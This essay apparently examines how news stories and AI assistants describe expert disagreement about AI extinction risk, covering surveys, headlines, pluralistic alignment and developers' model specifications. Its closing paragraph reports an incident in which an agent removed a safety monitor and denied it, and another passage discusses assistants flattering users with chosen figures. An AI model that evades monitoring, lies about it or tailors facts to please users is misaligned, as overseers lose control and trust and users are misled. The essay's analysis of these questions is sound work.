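A prominent person's estimate can also be reported as if it were a property of the technology. Hubinger wrote "I personally think". FOX LA's headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept the attribution but turned the 10 percent into a chance that AI "has". Briefly's *Shut It Down* described Hubinger as a former employee, perhaps confusing him with Coxon, and told readers that AI could kill every human being "and the people building it know it", although Coxon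 had written "believe" rather than "know". Scribner's opening does this more mildly when it says researchers "publicly acknowledged" a non-zero chance of extinction, because "acknowledged" implies that the chance is a fact.

Copying makes one report look like several. GDN Online and Nairobi Law Monthly ran nearly identical accounts of Hubinger's post, and a line about the BBC approaching Anthropic for comment shows that the text came from the BBC.

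GDN's version also said the debate was moving from whether AI truly poses a risk to how big the risk is. This is partly right, since few prominent skeptics call extinction impossible. But some estimates of the risk are so close to zero that the people giving them would call it no risk at all. Newport and Marcus were not arguing about the size of a danger they accepted.

Coxon wrote "could", which fits almost any probability, and Marcus's title denied that AI *will*. If the true chance were 10 percent, "AI could kill everyone" and "AI probably won't kill everyone" would both be accurate. A headline with room for only one of these statements will mislead some readers, and it will be more misleading if "probably won't" is shortened to "won't".

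### The case against reporting spreads

Reporting how expert opinion is spread would prevent most of these mistakes, but it could also lead a reporter to treat a poll as a finding about the world. That would be a problem because opinion isn't evidence, surveys go out of date as AI advances, and the minority is sometimes right.

The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* describes how quickly opinion changed after the discovery of nuclear fission in the late 1930s. Within months, physicists had realized that a bomb was possible. A survey of physicists from a year earlier would presumably have found very few who expected one. It would have represented expert opinion accurately but would not have helped anyone predict what was coming.

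AI surveys can age almost as badly. In April 2025, Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the London team had surveyed researchers before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A year later, Intelligibberish reported the result in the present tense, as what researchers "worry" about.

The tournament forecasters' record shows that a minority can be right. Anyone who expected AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was far from the median. But on green hydrogen and carbon removal, the people who expected slow progress did best. Being in a minority is no sign of being correct, and a reporter in 2022 could not have known which minority would turn out to be right.

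Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gave a better reason for listening to one particular minority. Its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the AI companies, found them increasingly "spooked", and thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Unreleased models are evidence that outsiders lack, but the September warnings were mostly forecasts of what comes next. Coxon told CNN that current models didn't scare him as much as the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, and Hubinger rated existing models as low-risk. Outsiders can examine the argument for those forecasts without access to the models.

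Ball drew the opposite conclusion, that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology which predicts that people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step away. Even if that is true on average, we can't infer from it whether Hubinger is overconfident. It would be more useful to ask him what he has seen, and which step of his argument depends on it, than to decide in advance how much to trust insiders.

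The spread of expert opinion is still worth reporting, because a reporter who drops it will rely on whichever expert is available to comment. But what experts think is a separate question from what the evidence shows. A survey can answer the first for a particular group at a particular date, while incidents, safety tests and the quality of the arguments bear on the second. When a new model does something that most experts thought was years away, the old survey is still an accurate record of what they thought, but the new result may be a good reason to think they were wrong.

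### When can a reporter state a claim plainly?

A reporter can state a claim as fact, without "experts say," when the claim is precise, doubters can inspect the evidence, and well-informed doubters either accept the claim or have no other explanation for the evidence. Agreement alone isn't enough, because 95 percent of researchers could share a hunch about the year 2100.

The New York Times essay contrasts AI, on which a decade of argument has produced no consensus, with three dangers that experts agree about: nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids. Experts do disagree about p(doom), but the comparison is slightly unfair, because physicists agreed that a nuclear bomb could be built, though not on the probability of nuclear war. AI experts also agree more about narrower claims than the quarrel over extinction suggests.

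A reporter can state without attribution that nobody has shown how to keep a superintelligent AI under control, even though Hubinger, Marcus and Newport disagree about how much this matters. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for it. Marcus, who thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, complained that none of the safety work the "doomers" sponsored has led to a demonstrated solution to the core problem. Newport would add that there is no superintelligence to control. Anyone with a working method could disprove the claim by publishing that method.

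Other claims from the September coverage come out differently:

- **Existing models can't take control from humanity.** Scribner cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report for this, and Hubinger's "low" fits it. A reporter can write it fairly plainly but has to give a date, since the next generation of models could make it false.
- **AI could cause human extinction.** A plain statement is accurate but too vague to be of much use.
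- **The chance of extinction within ten years is over 10 percent.** This needs Hubinger's name beside it every time. No test could confirm the figure, and even ten safe years would be only weak evidence against it, since someone who said 10 percent also expected to survive.
- **AI won't kill all humans by 2030.** If Marcus is right, reporters can state this plainly in January 2031.

A reporter may never be able to state the probability of extinction as a fact, but claims about what AI systems can do often become facts quite suddenly. Forecasts that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad were contested until July 2025, when it did. After that, reporters could state the result without surveying experts.

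One argument for bolder wording is that a mistake about extinction would be disastrous. *Nature and the machines*, a reply to the 2023 editorial, criticizes the journal for urging people to change the subject without considering the consequences of being wrong. The criticism seems fair, and it is a good reason for editors to keep covering the danger. But the severity of a danger doesn't make it more probable, so it can't justify writing "will" where the evidence supports "might".

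### Acting before the odds are settled

Governments and individuals often act against a danger without agreeing on its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He was not as alarmed as the founder, and wrote that he didn't really know how worried he ought to be. But he reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

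The calculation multiplies 0.001 by a world population of more than eight billion. It is correct only if "0.1 percent" means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a drop from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. Cutting a 5 percent risk by one-thousandth of its value would save about 400,000 expected lives. On Gowers's reading, the starting risk hardly matters, since going from 20 percent to 19.9 percent saves as many lives as going from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. It is harder to know whether the institute's work would achieve the cut, and no survey of p(doom) can help with that.

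The initial estimate of the risk matters for many policies, but people who disagree about it can still reach the same decision. Suppose mandatory safety tests would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever its size. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent would expect the tests to save 40 million lives, and someone who puts it at 0.4 percent would expect 3.2 million. Both could think the tests well worth doing. They might disagree about a total halt to AI development, which would mean giving up far more, because medicines and other benefits would arrive late or not at all.

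An essay in Scientific American takes roughly this position. It calls the claim that AI could kill everyone "not absurd", but rejects shutting AI down as a precaution because people care a great deal about its benefits. A reader could agree about the danger and still want a halt if they valued the benefits less.

The forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* tries to assume even less. It argues that we will develop superintelligence sooner or later, that we should allow at least a 1 percent chance of it within five years, and that we can't be confident of surviving long afterwards, so we shouldn't neglect the risk. Newport would reject the first premise. Anyone who accepts all three can reach the conclusion without a p(doom), but the conclusion is modest and doesn't settle how much to spend.

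Richards and his co-authors in Noema compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of hell makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it, however tiny, outweighs every other problem. This is a good objection to treating extinction as infinitely bad, but it doesn't apply to Gowers's calculation, which uses a finite number, eight billion people. A project that cut the risk by one part in a trillion would save less than a hundredth of one expected life, and nobody would fund it on those grounds. The objection is somewhat stronger if we also count everyone who might be born in the future, since that number could be enormous.

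The Noema essay also raises a more practical worry, that legislators and researchers have limited time and would spend less of it on surveillance, lost jobs and the military use of AI. This drawback of acting should be weighed like any other.

In some surveys, respondents now say directly whether they think a risk is too high, so they don't have to agree on its probability. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. Respondents who put the risk at 1 percent and at 20 percent could both have given that answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this danger, supported the survey.

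## How should an article or an AI assistant describe the disagreement?

Most mistakes in coverage of AI risk come from leaving something out, such as the deadline or the group of people who answered. Reporters can catch many of them by checking a draft for these details:

| Detail | Sample wording | What readers may assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "AI kills more than a tenth of humanity" | Every figure is about extinction |
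| Time limit | "by 2100" | The danger is a few years away |
| Population | "authors of papers at AI conferences" | All kinds of experts gave this answer |
| Date | "in October 2023" | The figures reflect current opinion |
| Median | "half answered 5 percent or more" | The person in the story is typical |
| Middle half | "the middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent" | Most experts answered close to the median |
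| Tails | "nine of the 59 answered 70 percent or more" | Nobody has an extreme view |
| Main reasons for disagreement | "some expect smaller disasters to push governments into acting" | The numbers have no arguments behind them |
| Stakes | "Coxon, who still owns equity in OpenAI" | The speaker has nothing to gain or lose |

A story should tell readers about any stake that the people it quotes have in the debate, including stakes other than company shares. A safety researcher, for example, may depend on grants from people who fear AI, and a critic may have a book to sell.

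The middle half of the answers can be hard to get, because summaries of surveys often give only a median. A reporter can ask the survey team for it. If the team can't supply it, the share of people who answered above some round number, such as 10 percent, gives readers much the same information about the spread.

With room for only two sentences, a reporter should keep the claim, the time limit, the population, the date, the median and one measure of spread. The AI Impacts survey provides all of them:

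> In 2023, 655 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power within 100 years. Half of them put it at 5 percent or more, and 41 percent put it at 10 percent or more.

The most important thing these two sentences leave out is why experts disagree. Readers can look up the arguments, but they can't tell from one expert's argument how many other experts accept it. The sentences can also omit speakers' stakes because they quote nobody. If the reporter uses one of them for a quotation, the reporter should also state the speaker's stake.

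### One set of figures, three stories

Suppose a reporter in the summer of 2026 is writing about AI and human survival, and has that year's results from LEAP's Wave 9 and from the Summit on Existential Security. All the figures in these three versions are real. Bold type marks the sentence that misleads in each of the two faulty ones. The camp version:

> **Experts have split into two camps over whether AI will destroy us.** One safety leader estimates a 95 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median member of a panel of AI experts estimates a 2 percent chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by then, if progress is slow.

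The second and third sentences are accurate, but they don't support the first. The reporter created the gap by taking the highest of 59 answers from one survey and the lower of two medians from the other. The two questions also concern different outcomes, so the same person could have given very different answers to them.

The next version treats one view as settled:

> **Experts have found that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.** The median expert puts the chance of a disaster that size from any cause at 15 percent if AI progress is rapid.

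The word "found" presents an estimate as a discovery, and the marked sentence omits that the 10 percent applies only if progress is rapid. A reporter who preferred the slow scenario could use the same survey to write that experts have found the danger to be small, at 2 percent. Both stories would cite the Forecasting Research Institute, and readers of one would have no reason to suspect that the other story existed.

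The distributional version is longer:

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median answer was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to push governments to act before so many people died, and others did not. Leaders of efforts to prevent such disasters tend to be more worried. In February, 59 of them estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent and the middle half between 14 and 50 percent.

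This version is about twice as long as the camp version and mentions no individuals, which is a drawback for a news story. The reporter can add people by saying where each one falls in the spread. After quoting a safety leader who says 70 percent, the reporter could add that this is "higher than 50 of the 59 answers in a February survey of people in the field." The reporter could also look for someone close to the median, who will probably give the least dramatic quote but represents more of the group.

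### When to name the sides

In a story about lobbying, the sides are usually the news. Here is an invented example:

> The Model Testing Bill would require companies to pay for outside tests before they release their most capable AI systems. Five AI companies have spent $4 million lobbying against it. Two safety charities and a trade union have spent $600,000 supporting it.

These two sides exist because the organizations chose them, and a reporter can check the spending in public filings. One way to test such a paragraph is to ask whether it would still be true if everyone involved had a different p(doom), as every sentence in the example would be.

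"Doomers back the bill and accelerationists oppose it" fails the test because it makes a claim about people's beliefs, which lobbying records don't show. If the article also discusses how dangerous AI is, the reporter should switch to the spread of expert opinion there. Otherwise readers may assume that expert opinion divides the same way as the spending.

### Overton and distributional pluralism

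People can now ask an AI assistant about the danger instead of reading an article, and the developer has to decide what a fair answer looks like. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined several ways for a model to represent people who disagree. (One is to answer from whatever viewpoint the user requests, such as that of a superforecaster.)

**Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant numbers of people would agree with it.

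**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as some group of people would. If *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* to question *x*, the condition is

*P*<sub>model</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *P*<sub>group</sub>(*y* | *x*)

for every answer. If a fifth of the group would say "no", the model should say "no" a fifth of the time. Developers have to estimate the right-hand side from surveys, so the target itself is uncertain, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For AI risk that is a serious limitation, because most of the researchers whom survey teams contact don't reply.

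An Overton-pluralistic answer to "Will AI kill us all?" might be:

> Nobody knows. Some researchers think it is likely, because AI systems could develop goals of their own and become too capable to stop. Others think the chance is small but still worth taking seriously. Still others think it is negligible, because AI depends on people for electricity and repairs, or because very capable AI is a long way off.

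This answer contains the main arguments, but a reader could easily assume that a third of researchers hold each view. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window can lead to false balance.

A distributionally pluralistic model would instead give each answer about as often as experts do. In the AI Impacts survey, 2,704 AI researchers estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. Of these, 42 percent answered below 5 percent, 20 percent gave at least 5 but less than 10, and 38 percent gave 10 or more. If 100 people each asked the model once, the answers they got would split in about the same proportions. Each person would see a single number, with no sign that someone else might get a different one.

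Despite the similar names, a distributionally pluralistic model reproduces the spread of opinion across many conversations, while distributional reporting describes that spread in one article. Sorensen and colleagues see such models as useful mainly for simulating a population, for example to pilot a survey.

They also suggest a remedy for false balance that comes much closer to good reporting, which is to state how much support each reasonable answer has. (They noted in 2024 that models struggled to do this.) With support added, the answer could be:

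> Most AI researchers who have answered surveys think AI probably won't lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, but many see a real chance that it will. In a 2023 survey about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better than people, 38 percent of researchers put the chance of such an outcome at 10 percent or more, and 42 percent put it below 5 percent. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the risk. People who worry doubt that anyone could control such machines, while those who don't often expect engineers to solve the problems along the way.

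"Probably not" is a safe summary of what researchers think, since fewer than one in five of them could have put the chance at 50 percent or more. It also answers the user's question directly, before any figures.

### Who draws the window?

Reporting how much support each view has doesn't settle which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues propose surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and keeping those that enough people consider reasonable. Suppose a developer instead counts how many people hold each view and keeps those with at least 20 percent support. Among published AI researchers, "extinction is likely" would be excluded. Among the safety leaders from the February summit, it would be included, because about a quarter of them answered 50 percent or more. The view that "the chance is below 5 percent" would be excluded, because none of those leaders gave an answer that low.

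Lowering the cutoff to 5 percent would include more views but would not help decide which population to use. Sorensen and colleagues raise the same problem for distributional pluralism when they ask whose answers a general-purpose system like ChatGPT should match. For AI risk, a sensible answer is to use more than one group and name each one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to describe significant views on contested questions fairly and to present the strongest arguments for each. It also told them to give views attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", which is close to weight-of-evidence reporting.

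In a mature science, widely accepted views usually have strong evidence behind them. On AI catastrophe, surveys measure how widely people accept each view, but there is little direct evidence about which view is right. An assistant that followed the rule would therefore rely mostly on acceptance, and would have to choose whose acceptance to count.

OpenAI also treated facts and values differently. It wanted its models to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, and to give relevant context without taking a stance on most moral questions. "Will AI kill us all?" is a factual question that nobody can yet answer. "Should governments stop companies from building superintelligence?" depends heavily on values. An assistant could answer the first with survey results and the second by laying out the arguments, but users often ask both at once.

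OpenAI has since revised the Spec. The October 2026 version reorganizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear, which matters here because an anxious user may hope for "no" and someone in the middle of an argument may hope for "yes".

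Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and judged them philosophically and practically similar. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. A question about extinction is a hard case because it combines an unanswerable factual question with the user's feelings and the developer's business.

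Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes factors and priorities for its model, Claude, to weigh, though it also lists some things Claude should never do. On political topics, Anthropic wants people across the spectrum to see Claude as fair and even-handed. A model that uses judgment can adapt to a frightened teenager or a legislator drafting a bill, whereas a fixed formula would give both the same paragraph. But outsiders can check whether a model follows a rule about proportions more easily than whether it uses good judgment.

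Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that models will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), which evaluates whether models follow their developers' specifications, reports that significant gaps remain. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, as Constantin noted.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a business that built a product on its models could also instruct the model to argue for one side of a controversy, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know it had done so. A campaign group could, for example, offer a chatbot that always argues for a halt to AI development. OpenAI applied a stricter standard to ChatGPT, where outside customization must not introduce bias that undermines users' ability to form informed opinions.

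### How to test an assistant's answers

Anthropic has published a test of political even-handedness that uses thousands of prompts covering hundreds of stances. In Anthropic's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models are now old. The results should be read with caution because Anthropic was grading its own product against its rivals', but it released the test so that others could rerun it.

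A model could score well on a test about politics and still describe AI risk badly. If a test rewards equal treatment of two opposing stances, an assistant could do well by giving "AI will almost certainly kill everyone" as much space as "AI probably won't", which would misrepresent what experts think.

Checking whether a model matches a survey would not be enough either. Sorensen and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the model's answers and the group's. A simple measure is half the sum of the differences between their shares in each range. The AI authors divided 42, 20 and 38 percent among the three ranges. A model that always answered "below 5 percent" would divide 100, 0 and 0, so its distance would be (58 + 20 + 38) ÷ 2, or 58 points. A model that always answered "5 percent" would divide 0, 100 and 0, for a distance of (42 + 80 + 38) ÷ 2, or 80 points. The model that always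 gave the correct median would therefore score worse than the one whose answer was always too low.

Standard training may make this kind of mismatch common. Sorensen and colleagues present early evidence that the usual alignment methods reduce distributional pluralism.

A better test for AI risk would treat each answer as a short piece of journalism. Researchers could ask the same question hundreds of times, with half of the simulated users sounding frightened and half sounding dismissive. For each answer, they would check whether it:

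- states the outcome, the time limit and the group that gave the estimate;
- matches the original survey;
- shows how widely people disagree, and why;
- keeps the same figures whichever mood the user is in.

The last check would show whether the assistant flatters users by choosing figures to suit them. An assistant might tell frightened users "2 percent" and dismissive users "10 percent", or the reverse, and each answer could still be accurate on its own.

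Researchers should also record whether the assistant gives its own forecast or reports what people think, since AI models' forecasts for 2100 have been well above the LEAP experts'. An assistant may give its own forecast if a user asks, but should label it as its own.

### The developer's conflict of interest

The companies that make ChatGPT and Claude earn money from AI, and it is hard to predict which way this would bias the chatbots' answers about how dangerous AI is. A company might want to play down the danger so that customers feel safe and legislators lose interest. It might also want to exaggerate the danger to make its products sound powerful, as Bode suspects.

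The models' forecasts don't follow a simple pattern either. Anthropic's staff have issued some of the best-known warnings, yet the company's Opus 5 gave the lowest probability of a catastrophe by 2050 on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, which was five times as large.

A developer's opinions can also enter through training, without anyone intending to mislead. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, partly because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This precaution is sensible, but the possibility of such flaws is also one of the main reasons people worry about AI. OpenAI's guidance has been more hopeful, since *SpecEval* lists "rational optimism" among the traits in the Model Spec. Either kind of training could affect which arguments an assistant gives the most weight.

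Citing outside surveys reduces the problem, because the company didn't produce the figure and the user can look it up. But the company can still influence which survey the assistant cites. It could have the assistant cite the superforecasters to reassure people, or the safety leaders to alarm them, and the figure would be accurate either way.

A developer could limit this freedom by publishing its selection rule in advance. The rule might require the assistant to cite the latest survey of each of three groups, such as AI researchers, forecasters and safety specialists, and to give the outcome and deadline for each figure. Outsiders could then check whether the assistant follows the rule. The assistant should also say who paid for a survey if the funder campaigns on the issue, since outside surveys aren't always disinterested.

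It also helps if an assistant discloses its developer's interest, with a sentence such as "OpenAI, which makes this assistant, has a financial interest in how people see the risks of AI." Users would then know to look for another source, but not how to correct the answer, because the interest could bias it in either direction. The assistant could do more by making criticism of its developer easy to get. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI counted selective emphasis and the omission of certain viewpoints as ways of steering users, and gave a critique of OpenAI as an example of a request the model should fulfill.

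Researchers can check for bias more directly with incidents than with probabilities, because they can compare an assistant's account of an incident with the public record. In October 2026, as Constantin reported, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Researchers could ask several companies' assistants whether AI systems have ever evaded supervision, and count how often each one mentions this case. They would need to repeat this with an incident at Anthropic and one at Google. If each assistant regularly left out its own maker's incidents but included its rivals', the conflict of interest would be affecting the answers.
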